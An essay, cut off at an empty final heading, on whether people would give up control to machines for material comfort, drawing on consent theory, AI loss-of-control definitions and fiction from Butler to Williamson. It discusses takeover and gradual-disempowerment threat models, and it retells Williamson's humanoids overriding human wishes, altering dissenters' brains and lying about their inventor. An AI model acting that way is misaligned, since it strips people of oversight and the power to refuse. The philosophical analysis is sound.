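# Would humanity willingly cede control to machines for material comfort?

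## What it would mean to give up control willingly

In works published in 1863 and 1872, the English satirist Samuel Butler raised the idea that people might let machines run their affairs in exchange for material comfort, and writers have argued over it since. The question is partly one for political philosophers, who have long asked what counts as agreeing to a ruler, and partly one for artificial intelligence researchers, who discuss a related problem called "loss of control". It concerns machine management, in which machines make the decisions that shape people's work, consumption and government, perhaps well enough that people live better than before. The machines need not be hostile or conscious.

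The question is hard to answer because "willingly", "control" and "comfort" each have several meanings, and the answer can change depending on which is meant. An imaginary town can help distinguish them. Its council buys software that recommends the yearly budget. In the first year the finance staff check the recommendation line by line and the council changes parts of it. By the fifth year the council trusts the software enough to let its budget pass unless a member objects within ten days, and nobody does. Over the next decade the budget officers retire and the town does not replace them, so by the fifteenth year nobody on the staff can draw up a budget. The roads are in better repair than before and taxes are lower.

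Comfort takes more than one form in this town. Residents get better roads for less money. Councillors get their evenings back and some relief from blame, which they might want even if the roads stayed the same. Comfort can also be a necessity. If the town had been close to bankruptcy when it bought the system, the council would have been choosing between the software and closed schools. The entry on *Contractarianism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that only a fine line separates people who give up their rights under threat of violence from people who accept a bad agreement under threat of poverty. Trading control for luxuries and trading it for food both count as trading it for comfort, but the first is much easier to call willing.

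### Control over the machine, or over one's own affairs

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common, clear definition of loss of control in writing on AI or in other safety-critical industries. Official definitions mostly concern control over the machine. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as reproduced in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes the risk as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) similarly treats control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it. By that standard, the town may have lost no control even in year fifteen, because the council can cancel the contract at its next meeting, even though it could not write a budget afterwards.

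Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, start from people's own aims instead. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They exclude goals that would come about anyway, such as wanting the sun to rise. In their example, a farmer who cannot cook goes hungry after a great harvest. This definition suits this report's question better because it covers choosing a goal as well as reaching it, and because people can lose control in this sense without any machine gaining it.

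It also makes control relative to the level of the decision. A council that stops setting the parks budget may still decide what it cares about more, such as whether taxes stay low and the libraries stay open. Chin and colleagues connect this with what Di Nucci (2020) called the control paradox, in which keeping control of a higher aim can require giving up lower-level decisions. In their example, a delivery company leaves the driving to its drivers and still gets its parcels delivered. The loss of control is therefore serious only at the higher level, when the council can no longer decide what the budget is for or change how the town makes one.

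Ceding control means giving up the power to set aims, contest decisions and change arrangements, with no realistic way to take it back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) draws the boundary in much the same place. It describes meaningful human agency as not requiring people to supervise every action or understand every component.

Whether control has been given up also depends on who held it, and "humanity" is hard to treat as a single holder. A council can decide for residents who disagree with it, but no council decides for everyone alive. "To machines" is also ambiguous. A company supplies the town's system and can alter it, so residents who think they have handed the budget to a machine may have handed it to the supplier. One expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that drew on 272 specialists, feared that reliance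 on the tools of two leading companies would increase the influence of those companies' owners.

### What counts as agreeing

A resident who likes the new roads approves of the system, but that doesn't mean she has consented to it. The philosopher A. John Simmons drew this distinction in a 1976 paper, summarized online in *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*. Consent as an attitude is simply approval, while consent as an act gives someone else a special right to do what only the consenter was free to do before. A person can approve of an arrangement she was never asked about. A councillor can also vote for one he dislikes because he is embarrassed to be the lone dissenter.

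Silence can count as an act of consent. In Simmons's example, a chairman announces a new time for a board meeting and asks for objections, and the members consent by raising none. Simmons sets five conditions for such consent. People must know that their consent is at issue. They must have a reasonable period to object and know how to do so. They must also know when that period ends. Objecting must be reasonably easy, and it must not have extremely harmful consequences.

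Philosophers have long disputed the last of these conditions. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes held that people who submit to a conqueror consent to his rule. John Locke denied this, but thought that living in a country amounted to tacit consent to its government. David Hume replied, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007) recounts, that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep does not consent to the captain's authority by staying on board when the only way off is to drown. On Hobbes's view, nearly any submission to machines would be willing, but on Hume's, people who could not survive without the machines cannot show their consent merely by continuing to use them.

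### Four tests

We can distinguish the terms that people in this debate tend to conflate by asking whether people knew what control they were handing over, whether they had a real alternative, whether they agreed, and whether they could take it back.

Delegation is handing a task or decision to another while keeping the power to overrule and recall it. The law of agency uses the same idea. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), an agent acts on the principal's behalf and "subject to the principal's control". *Delegation Rights* (2026), which deals with people who let software agents use their online accounts, puts the right to revoke first among the conditions of delegation because without it delegation starts to resemble a transfer. Some definitions blur the distinction between delegating control and losing it. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial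 Intelligence*, loss of human agency covers both people delegating key decisions and AI systems making decisions that diminish human control. Read loosely, that definition would include the town in its first year, when the staff were still correcting the figures.

People depend on something when they cannot give it up without unbearable hardship. They may fully agree to this dependence, and most people depend on a water company without feeling ruled by it. But dependence erodes both the alternative and people's ability to take back control.

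Consent means agreeing to an arrangement one understands while having a real alternative. Acquiescence means not resisting an arrangement one never chose. Drift means losing control through many separate steps, none of which was a decision to give it up.

| | Did people know? | Had they an alternative? | Did they agree? | Could they take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes |
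| Dependence | Not necessarily | Only at great cost | Not necessarily | Only at great cost |
| Consent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Acquiescence | Often | Sometimes | No | Sometimes |
| Drift | Each step, not the sum | Early on, less later | To the steps at most | Less and less |
| Ceding control | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | No |

Whether people have ceded control depends only on whether they can take it back (the last column), though they may reach that point by consent, acquiescence or drift. To cede control willingly is therefore to consent to something that one cannot undo. The classic model is Hobbes's social contract, in which subjects both authorise a sovereign to act as their representative and give up their right of governing themselves. Pomona College's lecture notes *Hobbes's Social Contract* distinguish these two acts. Authorising a representative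 could be ordinary delegation, but giving up the right is what the philosopher Jean Hampton called an "alienation contract". Hobbes thought this reasonable because he thought life without a sovereign was so bad. Locke left the people a right of revolution, so they could take control back.

Control can be more or less difficult to take back. One definition of loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* requires "no clear path to regaining control" over the AI systems. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes another from the same report, in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Those two conditions are very different. In year one the town could drop the system in an afternoon. In year five it would need some hard weeks from officers who still remember the work. In year fifteen it would have to hire a budget officer from another town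 and wait while she learned the accounts, which is expensive but possible. So the town is heavily dependent but has not yet ceded control. If every town bought the same system and let its staff go, however, there would be nobody to hire, and people would have to relearn the work from old records and by trial and error. This is one reason a loss that is harmless for one town might not be harmless for humanity. Even then, as Sienicki and Sienicki insist, evidence that people have come to depend on machines is not enough to show that the loss is permanent.

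### One town, three accounts

A defender of the council can describe all this as consent. The members voted in open session for both the system and the default rule. They knew how to object and had ten days to do it, much like the members of Simmons's board. Other towns still employed budget officers, so an alternative was easy to see, and residents could have elected a council that promised to bring the old method back. The philosopher Mark Murphy would go further. He treats the surrender of judgement as a kind of consent, in which a person accepts another's authority in some sphere by letting the other's practical judgements replace her own. On his view, a council consents to the system's authority when it stops second-guessing the system.

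Residents might call it acquiescence, since nobody asked them. They received lower taxes, but Simmons pointed out that receiving a benefit from the state is different from accepting it, and residents have no practical way to refuse a repaired road. The ten-day rule also looks less generous by year fifteen. A councillor who objects must offer another budget, and no one in the building can help her write it, so objecting is still allowed but no longer reasonably easy. The council keeps formal authority, the right to decide, while real authority goes to whoever controls the information and the initiative. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew this distinction in 1997, and *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies it to AI.

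The third account is drift. The purchase was meant to save staff time, the default rule to shorten meetings, and each unfilled post to reduce that year's payroll. The council never voted on whether the town should remain able to govern its own money. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a similar "passive" loss of control, in which people stop exercising oversight because they strongly trust a system's decisions and nothing requires them to check. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) adds that overseers who receive too many requests for approval may start approving them by habit. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes managers giving way to AI decision-makers "not because anyone consciously aims to surrender authority" but because holding out would put a firm at a disadvantage.

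All three accounts fit the outline of the story. They differ partly in whom they are about, since only the councillors voted, and partly in the period they cover. But some of the disagreement is about facts the outline leaves out. If the last budget officer warned the council before she retired that nobody would be able to do her job, and the council discussed the warning and voted not to replace her, that would be strong evidence for consent. If no one noticed the loss of her skills until an auditor asked in year fifteen, it was drift. In real cases too, high rates of use or approval cannot separate the three accounts without evidence of what people knew and what else they could have done.

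### Prediction and judgement

Experiments, surveys and present behaviour can provide evidence for or against the prediction that people would accept machine management. Whether they would be right to accept it is a separate question that requires a judgement about what makes a life or a society good, and people could be wrong whether they accept or refuse.

Even if everyone would agree to exchange control for comfort, that would not settle whether they should, or make the exchange legitimate. Ronald Dworkin objected to imaginary social contracts on the ground that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all", and by the same reasoning, the fact that people would agree does not mean that they have agreed. Actual consent may not be enough either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most theorists hold that consent to be another person's slave creates no obligation, however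 sincere it is. David Estlund has argued that refusal is also void when a person morally ought to accept the authority they are refusing. If he is right, a sufficiently good machine government might have authority over people who rejected it. Critics doubt that this is a theory of consent at all, since it gives the person's own will such a small role.

Four answers have emerged.

- People would accept, and that is the danger. Comfort would work as a bribe, and those who took it would lose something worth more than what they got.
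- People would accept, and they would be right to. Kind and competent machine rule would be worth having, even against the charge of domination, which is the complaint that a power able to interfere with people at will wrongs them whether or not it ever does.
- People would refuse. They value making their own decisions enough to give up some comfort for it.
- Control would pass without anyone agreeing to it. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the modern version, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as machines replace them there, with no machine revolt.

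## Samuel Butler's argument, 1863 to 1872

Samuel Butler wrote early versions of all four answers, but he gave them to different speakers and may not have believed any of them. After refusing to become a clergyman, he moved to New Zealand in 1859 and farmed sheep there for almost five years. He read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived, and it influenced him greatly, according to Taylor and Dorin, who trace the history of self-reproducing machines. In December 1862 he defended the book in a dialogue for *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper. Darwin saw a copy and thought it accurate enough to send to an editor for reprinting.

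Butler published his first piece on machines, a letter headed "Darwin among the Machines", in *The Press* on 13 June 1863 under the name Cellarius. He published two more after returning to England. "The Mechanical Creation", an enlarged version of the letter, came out in a London paper, *The Reasoner*, on 1 July 1865. "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, "drunken night-work") came out in *The Press* four weeks later and contradicted the letter. R. A. Streatfeild reprinted both *Press* articles in Butler's *Canterbury Pieces* (1914).

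Butler expanded the machine material again for *Erewhon; Or, Over the Range*, a satirical novel he published anonymously at the end of March 1872. Its narrator, Higgs, finds a hidden country whose people destroyed most of their machines centuries earlier and are horrified by his watch. Three chapters called "The Book of the Machines" contain the treatise that persuaded them to destroy the machines.

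### The letter of 1863

Cellarius starts from the rapid progress of machines, from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship, while animals and plants have hardly changed. He thinks that usefulness to people has shaped machines as natural selection shaped living things, so people create their own successors by improving machines for their own benefit. He expects these successors to surpass humans morally as well as physically, since they will feel no avarice, jealousy or guilt.

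Cellarius predicts that humans will then be to machines what the horse and the dog are to humans, and thinks people will probably be better off than in their "present wild state". He argues that people treat their animals kindly on the whole, and that machines will have good reason to treat people the same way, because they will need people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. To illustrate this dependence, he imagines that every animal in Great Britain dies while the country is cut off from foreign trade. The loss of human life would be fearful, and machines without people would fare as badly or worse. He admits that this would change if machines could reproduce by themselves, and expects people to help them do so because it would be in people's interest.

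The comparison with domestic animals is partly a joke. Cellarius claims that meat-eating has added far more to the happiness of animals than it has taken away, and he reassures his readers that machines can't eat people. But Butler kept sheep and knew that looking after a flock involves culling. In his 1862 dialogue, the character who defends Darwin explains that careful culling improves a flock, and he tells a squeamish friend that the struggle for life is no more horrid than roast mutton. When Cellarius promises that domesticated man will "continue to exist, nay even to improve", a reader who remembered the dialogue might have wondered whether the machines would improve people by culling them.

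After these reassurances, Cellarius abruptly calls for war to the death against every machine of every sort. If that is impossible, he adds, the harm is already done, and people are "absolutely acquiescent" in their bondage. Acquiescence doesn't follow, because people who can't destroy their machines may depend on them without liking the arrangement or having chosen it. Hume's sleeping passenger likewise didn't consent to the voyage by staying on a ship he couldn't leave.

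### The case for giving in

In the letter, one writer both promises comfort and demands war. In *Erewhon*, Butler separated the two. The author of the treatise, an Erewhonian professor, demands action against the machines and reports the case for comfort as the opinion of other people, many of whom seem to him ready to accept a dishonourable future. Butler also strengthened their case. Cellarius had said little about why people would go along with machine rule, and the Erewhonians who favour it have a fairly complete argument:

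1. People are unsentimental about their material interests.
2. Most of them will therefore accept any arrangement that feeds and clothes them better for less money.
3. The change will come too gradually to shock anyone's sense of what is due to them, and people and machines will never want such different things that they come to blows.
4. The machines will need people to build, feed and repair them, so they will treat people well for as long as people are useful.
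5. It is unreasonable to envy a benefactor, or to turn down a benefit because someone else gains more from the same arrangement.

They conclude that people will give in, will be far better off than they are now, and would be foolish to refuse.

This argument mixes a prediction with a judgement. The claims about material interests and gradual change support the prediction that people would accept machine rule, while those about good treatment and envy support the judgement that they would be right to. Someone could agree with the prediction and reject the judgement, as the professor does when he warns that so many of his countrymen are ready to give in.

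The claim about gradual change is in tension with the claim about food and clothing. If cheaper goods were enough to win people over, the speed of the change would hardly matter. Slowness matters because people also have a sense of their own dignity and might rebel if they saw the whole change at once. The argument therefore partly implies that people who understood the bargain might refuse it. When bondage arrives by what the Erewhonians call "imperceptible approaches", nobody has consented to it, so the argument ends up describing drift rather than willing acceptance.

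Its defenders could reply that a gradual transition changes people instead of deceiving them. They already say that the power of custom is enormous, and people who grow up under an arrangement may sincerely want it. That is a better argument, but those people would never have been offered the alternative.

The Erewhonians who promise good treatment expect it to last only while man is "in any way profitable to the machines". They also expect the machines to rule with a rod of iron, so they are promising care without freedom. Atmore (2014), in *Notes on the argument-structure of Samuel Butler's 'Book of the machines'*, describes the result as survival by grace of the machines' forbearance.

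The point about envy addresses only one reason for refusing machine rule. Someone who resents the machines for gaining more than she does may well be unreasonable. But someone else might not care what the machines gain, and object only that she can no longer decide how she lives. The Erewhonians who favour machine rule have no reply to this because they treat every refusal as jealousy.

### The professor's reply

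The professor disputes none of the premises. He says he has nothing in common with people who can argue this way, and that he shrinks with horror from believing that anything could ever surpass his race. He adds that he would feel the same horror if he believed his remotest ancestors were not human, and would lose all self-respect.

As Atmore paraphrases him, the professor argues that we don't like to think of apes as our ancestors, so we shouldn't be calm about the prospect of machines replacing us. The comparison undercuts his argument. Darwin had published *The Descent of Man* in 1871, the year before the novel came out, and a reader who accepted it already believed in the ancestry that horrified the professor. If his horror was no guide to the past, such a reader had little reason to trust it about the future.

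The joke weakens the professor's argument less than it first seems to. Horror at our ancestry is useless because nobody can change it, but people may still be able to change what comes after them, and horror at a future they could prevent might be a reason to prevent it. However, the professor doesn't explain why that future would be bad for people who were well fed, well clothed and content.

It is hard to say how much of this Butler believed. In *Erewhon*, the professor reports the case for giving in as other people's view, and Higgs translates the professor, admitting to many probable errors and to replacing some Erewhonian names and ideas with English ones. Butler had also made a habit of writing against himself. In February 1863, under the initials A. M., he criticised his own dialogue on Darwin, calling its author rash and very possibly mistaken. He later told Darwin that he had "assumed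 another character" because people whose opinion he valued had severely criticised the dialogue in his hearing. "Lucubratio Ebria" similarly treats Cellarius as a previous correspondent who had made a mistake.

### Competition and the cost of turning back

The professor expresses horror, but his arguments are more persuasive. Many of them try to show that machines might become conscious. He points out that a mollusc has little consciousness and that machines have developed much faster than animals did. He even attributes "low cunning" to potatoes because they grow towards the light in a dark cellar. But his best arguments about control would be just as strong if machines never became conscious.

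One of these arguments is about competition. People who neglect their machines or use worse ones fall behind rivals who don't, and as a result they suffer discomfort and perhaps die. The machines cannot compete with one another directly, so people do it for them. Unlike the promise of better food and clothing, this pressure can make people give way even if they don't prefer comfort to control. A mill owner might gladly earn less to keep his old looms and his old way of working, but if the mill across the river buys new looms, he may have to buy them too or close.

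The professor also argues that people depend on machines, and would be extinct in six weeks without them. But the machines, he says, "will only serve on condition of being served", and in his time large numbers of people already work for them. He describes the stoker as a kind of cook for his engine, which miners, coal merchants and ships' crews keep supplied.

He also discusses a train driver who believes he can stop his engine whenever he pleases. According to Atmore, the driver stops when a signalman tells him to or something blocks the line. He also stops because he has learned to, and because the railway company pays him for stopping when he should and sacks him for stopping when he shouldn't. The professor wants to show that human actions are as determined as a machine's, so a machine's regularity doesn't prove that it lacks life. The driver is an equally good example of someone who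 operates a machine but has very little say over how to use it.

Steam power has allowed the population to multiply, and the professor says that suddenly giving it up would be like doubling the population without any more food to go round. He expects "a general break-up and time of anarchy" such as nobody has known before. In his view, people must choose between great suffering now and being slowly superseded by machines. If he is right, delay makes the choice harder, because the population that depends on steam keeps growing.

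This makes the professor more moderate than Cellarius, who wanted to return to the primeval condition of the race, while the professor proposes only to stop further progress and destroy the improvements of the last three hundred years. It also gives him a reason for urgency that doesn't depend on self-respect. A person who cared only about comfort might accept some hardship now to avoid a much worse dependence later, if she expected the machines to stop treating people well.

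### The reply that machines are limbs

Butler gave the professor one serious opponent, the author of a rival treatise, who argues that machines are part of the human body, as a spade extends the hand and glasses extend the eye. He calls man a "machinate mammal" whose machines are detachable limbs. Butler had developed this argument earlier in "Lucubratio Ebria", which describes an umbrella as an organ for keeping off rain and says a man's memory "goes in a pocket-book". He also wrote there that it is a mistake to think of machines as creatures and to expect them to triumph over mankind.

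If this is right, the question of ceding control to machines hardly arises, because a machine, like a leg, is part of the person who uses it. Gradual dependence also looks less sinister. According to "Lucubratio Ebria", early humans learned to walk upright by carrying sticks, and the plough, the ship and the printing press later made people what they are. People needed these tools as they need their hands, and few felt ruled by them.

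But people can call a machine a limb even when they don't control it the way they control their own limbs. The budget software in the imaginary town was something like a limb in the first year, when the staff corrected its figures. It was much less like one in the fifteenth, when nobody on the staff could draw up a budget without it, though the town might have described it in the same words in both years.

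Butler also saw that some people own far more of these limbs than others. A train, he wrote, is a foot that five hundred people may own at once if they can pay the fare. A rich man can sail from New Zealand to England whenever he likes, while a poor man can go only as far as his legs will carry him. Butler called the Rothschilds, the banking family, "the most astonishing organisms that the world has ever yet seen". He added that ordinary people respect the rich with the same affectionate reverence that a dog feels for man.

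Cellarius had compared humanity to a dog and the machines to its master. "Lucubratio Ebria" reuses this comparison, but the dog is now a person with little money and the master is a person with a great deal of machinery. Butler was joking, and he admitted at once that these sentences were open to question. But under the limb theory, the machines' owners, like the company that supplied the town's software, replace the machines as rulers.

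### The refusal

In the novel the professor wins, and the Erewhonians destroy every invention of the previous 271 years. They settle on that period after several years of arguing over whether to save a kind of mangle that washerwomen used, which is destroyed too. The machinists and the anti-machinists fight a civil war that kills half the population. By the time Higgs arrives, the country has roughly the technology of late medieval Europe, and its people are handsome, hospitable and apparently content without steam.

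*Erewhon* contains the best-known argument that people would trade control for comfort, but the people in its story refuse the trade and give up a great deal to do so. The professor had predicted that others would share his horror so widely that the country would act, and in Butler's plot he is right. The Erewhonians who favoured machine rule are wrong partly because they had counted on the change being too gradual for anyone to notice, and the professor describes all of it at once to people who can still act.

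The plot is not evidence of what people would do, and Butler does not present the refusal as wise. Just after the machine chapters, Higgs calls the Erewhonians a people "easily led by the nose", quick to sacrifice common sense to logic whenever a philosopher appears. But in the preface to the second edition, written in June 1872, Butler says they ignore every argument about the money and happiness their folly wastes, unless they can see the money dropping out of their pockets or feel immediate physical pain. The two descriptions conflict, and Butler admitted that the book had more than a few inconsistencies. People like those in the preface would be slow to resist a loss of control that came with material comfort.

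### Satire or forecast

Early reviewers thought the machine chapters were meant to make Darwin's theory look absurd. Butler denied this in the same preface, writing that few things would be more distasteful to him than any attempt to laugh at Darwin. He said he was surprised that no reviewer had thought of the book at which "such an example of the specious misuse of analogy" seemed most naturally aimed, but he declined to name it. In a letter to Darwin, he identified it as *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which Joseph Butler, an Anglican bishop and no relation, defended religion by comparing it with the course of nature.

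Scholars have proposed other targets too. In a 1975 article, Hans-Peter Breuer connected the chapters with the argument from design, which holds that living things are so much like machines that someone must have designed them. Atmore agrees that Butler was thinking of William Paley, whose *Natural Theology* (1802) made that argument famous. He thinks Butler accepted the likeness but drew the opposite conclusion. He also thinks Butler was mocking Darwin's comparison between natural selection and animal breeding, though he finds the book less critical of Darwin than most readers suppose. Herbert Sussman has suggested that Butler meant the evolution of machines as whimsy but may have been seriously interested in the idea that living things are a kind of mechanism.

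If Butler's target is bad analogy, he meant part of the case for giving in to the machines to fail. The Erewhonians who favour machine rule argue by analogy that machines will depend on people as people depend on their livestock, and will therefore be as kind as a good farmer. They also claim that most people accept what makes them better off, get used to slow changes, and fall behind if they shun useful machines. These claims about human behaviour don't rest on analogy, so they could be true even if Butler made them in jest.

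Butler probably did not intend to forecast machine rule. The professor wonders what machines may become in twenty million years, and Cellarius says only that their supremacy is a question of time. In his 1901 preface, Butler recalled that an early article, almost certainly "Lucubratio Ebria", treated machines "from a different point of view" from the letter and led him to the theory in *Life and Habit*, which he still believed to be quite sound. So he went on to develop the idea about limbs, and he did not similarly endorse the claim that machines would become supreme.

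Many recent readers have taken the letter literally, although Butler told his readers in the 1865 article that Cellarius was mistaken. The letter circulated widely on social media after Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy shared it, and headlines such as Slashdot's *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom* followed. Singularity Weblog's *Samuel Butler and the Technological Singularity* treats the call to destroy every machine as Butler's own view and says he foresaw what was coming and feared it.

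Butler's relevant claim about the future is that most people would not resist ceding control to machines if the machines fed and clothed them better for less and the change came slowly. He offered no evidence for this beyond his readers' knowledge of human nature, but evidence could support or refute the claim, whatever he meant by it.

### From the first reviews to Turing

The publishers Chapman and Hall turned *Erewhon* down in 1871 because their reader thought it a philosophical work with little chance of becoming popular. The first edition sold out in about three weeks, which Butler attributed mainly to early reviews in the *Pall Mall Gazette* and *The Spectator*. In 1873 a reviewer for the *Otago Witness*, a New Zealand newspaper, called it the best English satirical fiction since *Gulliver's Travels*. According to Atmore, it was the only book that ever made Butler any money, and the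 machine chapters caused a particular sensation. George Orwell praised it in a 1945 broadcast, saying that it had taken great imagination in Butler's day to see that machinery could be dangerous as well as useful.

The mathematician Alan Turing had liked Butler's novel since his youth. His mother thought it might have prompted his idea of building an intelligent machine, and he listed "The Book of the Machines" among the references of his 1950 paper on whether machines can think. A year later he cited the novel in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*. He said that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that we would have to expect them to take control at some stage, in the way Butler describes.

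Readers disagree about how seriously Turing meant it. A 2018 post on Oxford University Press's blog takes his mention of a satire as a sign of irony. As evidence it quotes his remark that we might equally be superseded by the pig or the rat. But he made that remark in a different broadcast, and went on to say that the danger from machines was much closer and "certainly something which can give us anxiety". IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic* notes that he mentioned Butler's satire approvingly. He may have been teasing his listeners and still have thought the outcome possible, since he was serious about building the machines.

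Turing expected machines to take control for a different reason from Butler's. He thought they would be cleverer than people, and he did not mention better food or cheaper clothing. He also thought the attempt to build such machines would meet great opposition, especially from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs.

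## How later fiction developed the idea

Butler's Erewhonians expected machines to treat people well because the machines would still need them. The novelist George Eliot soon dropped that premise in *Shadows Of The Coming Race*, a comic dialogue in her last book, *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879).

### Machines that need nobody

Eliot's narrator has a friend, Trost, who consoles him with the thought that machines will soon do all the unpleasant work. Trost imagines someone cleaning all of London by pressing a brass button now and then, which would free many minds for science and poetry. When the narrator worries that machines will supersede people, Trost reassures him that machines are only extensions of the human body and can't do without us, two arguments that Butler's readers would have recognised.

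The narrator answers that, on Trost's own account, better machines need less looking after. They might end up finding their own fuel, repairing themselves and reproducing. This is a better reply than its comic setting suggests, because every improvement that spares people the work of tending machines also makes the machines less dependent on people. Trost therefore can't promise both ever more leisure and machines that still depend on people as much as before.

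Nobody in Eliot's future agrees to cede control to machines. People deteriorate because they have too little to do, until most of them are "pale, pulpy, and cretinous", and natural selection then removes them. Butler's professor had worked hard to show that machines might one day be conscious, but Eliot's narrator thinks they will do better without consciousness. He imagines a parliament of machines in which one member discharges an electric current at another "entirely without animosity". The Erewhonians had said it was unreasonable to envy machines for gaining more from the arrangement than people did, but in Eliot's version nobody is left to benefit.

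### Comfort and lost skill

In *The Machine Stops*, the English novelist E. M. Forster (1909) gave people almost everything the Erewhonians had promised. Each person lives alone in an identical underground room, where buttons bring food, music, clothes, hot baths and conversation with thousands of friends. In return, they have lost the surface of the earth, the use of their muscles, and any say in where they live or whether they have children. Vashti, a lecturer, would like a smaller bed but can't have one, because beds are the same size everywhere and changing that would mean vast alterations to the Machine.

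Forster's main addition to Butler is that comfort destroys the skills people would need to live without it. The engineers who understood the Machine left full directions before they died, and each successor has mastered a part, but there is "not one who understood the monster as a whole". When the Machine begins to fail, the authorities ask the inhabitants of Sumatra to familiarise themselves with the central power station, which is in France. Unlike the imaginary town with the budget software, which could have hired an officer from elsewhere, Forster's people have only the old directions.

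In Forster's story, some people once refused, and the bones of those expelled after a Great Rebellion still lie around the exits as a lesson to the rest. Vashti's generation acquiesces, and Forster shows how an alternative can vanish while hardly anyone minds. By the time the Central Committee abolishes the respirators people need to go outside, almost nobody wants to go. Only a few lecturers complain, and they soon find that they can put together a lecture on the sea from other lectures on the sea. The Committee isn't really in charge either. Forster writes that it yielded to "some invincible pressure" from a source nobody knew.

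Vashti can complain about faults in her music only to the committee that is failing to mend them, and it won't tell her whether anyone else has complained. After a while she comes to hear the Machine's gasps as part of the symphony, and other people get used to mouldy fruit and stinking bath water. If surveyed then, they would have said they were fairly satisfied, even though the service was falling apart.

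Paul March-Russel, in *When the Machine Stops*, thinks the story is partly about people's shrinking ability to imagine an alternative and share it with others. For example, Vashti's son Kuno escapes through an old ventilation shaft and sees a woman living on the surface, but Vashti is certain that nothing can live there and concludes that he is mad. If Kuno is right, people stay underground as much because of this false belief as because of the bad air.

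Forster objects to the Machine both because it can stop and because it can leave people unhappy even while it works. Better maintenance could answer only the first objection. Kuno is unhappy before anything breaks. When he calls his mother, he tells her that he sees "something like you" on the screen and that he wants to see her in person.

### Contentment made to order

In *Brave New World* (1932), Aldous Huxley imagined a state that prevents most people from ever feeling as Kuno does. Humans govern it, so strictly speaking nobody in the novel cedes control to machines. The Erewhonians relied on custom, but Huxley's World Controllers have a way to make sure that people like the bargain. They grow embryos in bottles, stunt the ones meant for menial jobs, and teach children in their sleep to love the rank and work they will have. Adults get secure jobs, good health until about sixty, plenty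 of sex and a pleasant drug called soma. They have no families, no serious art and very little science.

After a long war and an economic collapse, many people were ready to accept almost any state control for the sake of a quiet life. Others resisted, and the authorities machine-gunned 800 of them at Golders Green in London and gassed 2,000 more at the British Museum. The Controllers eventually decided that force did not work and turned to conditioning. The people who consented did so when the alternative seemed to be destruction, and their descendants were conditioned without being asked.

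Mustapha Mond, the Controller for Western Europe, defends the trade to a young man known as the Savage, who grew up outside that society on a reservation in New Mexico. Mond used to be a physicist and keeps forbidden books in his safe, and he admits that the state has sacrificed art and truth for happiness and stability. He also cites two experiments, which Huxley invented. The Controllers cleared Cyprus and let 22,000 people of the highest caste run it. Within six years they were fighting a civil war that killed 19,000, and the survivors asked the Controllers to take over again. In Ireland the Controllers cut the working day to four hours, and people became restless and took more soma.

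The Savage replies that he claims the right to be unhappy. When Mond says this includes the right to disease, hunger and fear, the Savage claims those too. No character in these works refuses more plainly, though his upbringing shaped him too: he learned what to want from Shakespeare and the reservation's religion. Mond may have had the freer choice. As a young man, he could have gone into exile on an island and continued with physics, or trained to become a Controller. He chose to become a Controller, so the novel's best advocate of comfort gave up the work he loved mainly for a share of power rather than for comfort.

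### Compulsory care

In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (Astounding Science Fiction, July 1947), sleek black humanoids open a showroom in a small town, offering free trials and promising "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". They ask for no payment down, but they want customers to sign over their property in exchange. Underhill, who sells an older and clumsier kind of robot, refuses. Then one of his salesmen resigns because his new humanoid has told him he needn't work, and a customer wants her money back on a robot she bought the week before. A humanoid has already told Underhill, "You have no choice, really," and invited him to consult his lawyer. The bank, impressed by the humanoids' large deposit, will no longer finance him.

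This is Butler's argument about competition from the point of view of someone who is losing. Underhill's neighbours accept the humanoids gladly, and each one who does leaves him with fewer customers and less credit. Nobody is threatened into signing, but while the first people to sign could have refused and carried on as before, the last to sign the same form have no real alternative.

The Libertarian Futurist Society gave the story its Hall of Fame award in 2018, and William H. Stoddard wrote an appreciation of it for the society, *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*. The story is slightly awkward for libertarians because the humanoids first gain power through contracts and a better product.

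The humanoids then take away anything that carries a risk. They intend to do all the driving because they consider it too dangerous for people, and they expect to need no police once they supervise everyone. In its review of *The Humanoids*, Kirkus Reviews says their rule leaves no room for anything dangerous, exciting or new. When their promise to obey people conflicts with their promise to protect them, the humanoids put protection first.

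The machines also treat serious objection as an illness. According to Troynovant's *Perfect Servants*, they operate on people's brains to remove the impulse to rebel and the memory of having rebelled. They do this to Sledge, the scientist who invented them and later tried to stop them. Afterwards, in the ending, which Writing Atlas' *With Folded Hands* also covers, they blame a brain tumour for his belief that he invented them. Underhill understands what will happen to him if he looks unhappy, so he hurriedly tells them that everything is wonderful.

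The Erewhonians had predicted that people and machines would never want such different things that they would fight. In Williamson's story this comes true because the machines alter anyone who disagrees with them. Asking his characters whether they were satisfied would not reveal much either, because Underhill notices what is wrong and lies about it, whereas Forster's Vashti had stopped noticing.

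### Rule that nobody can see

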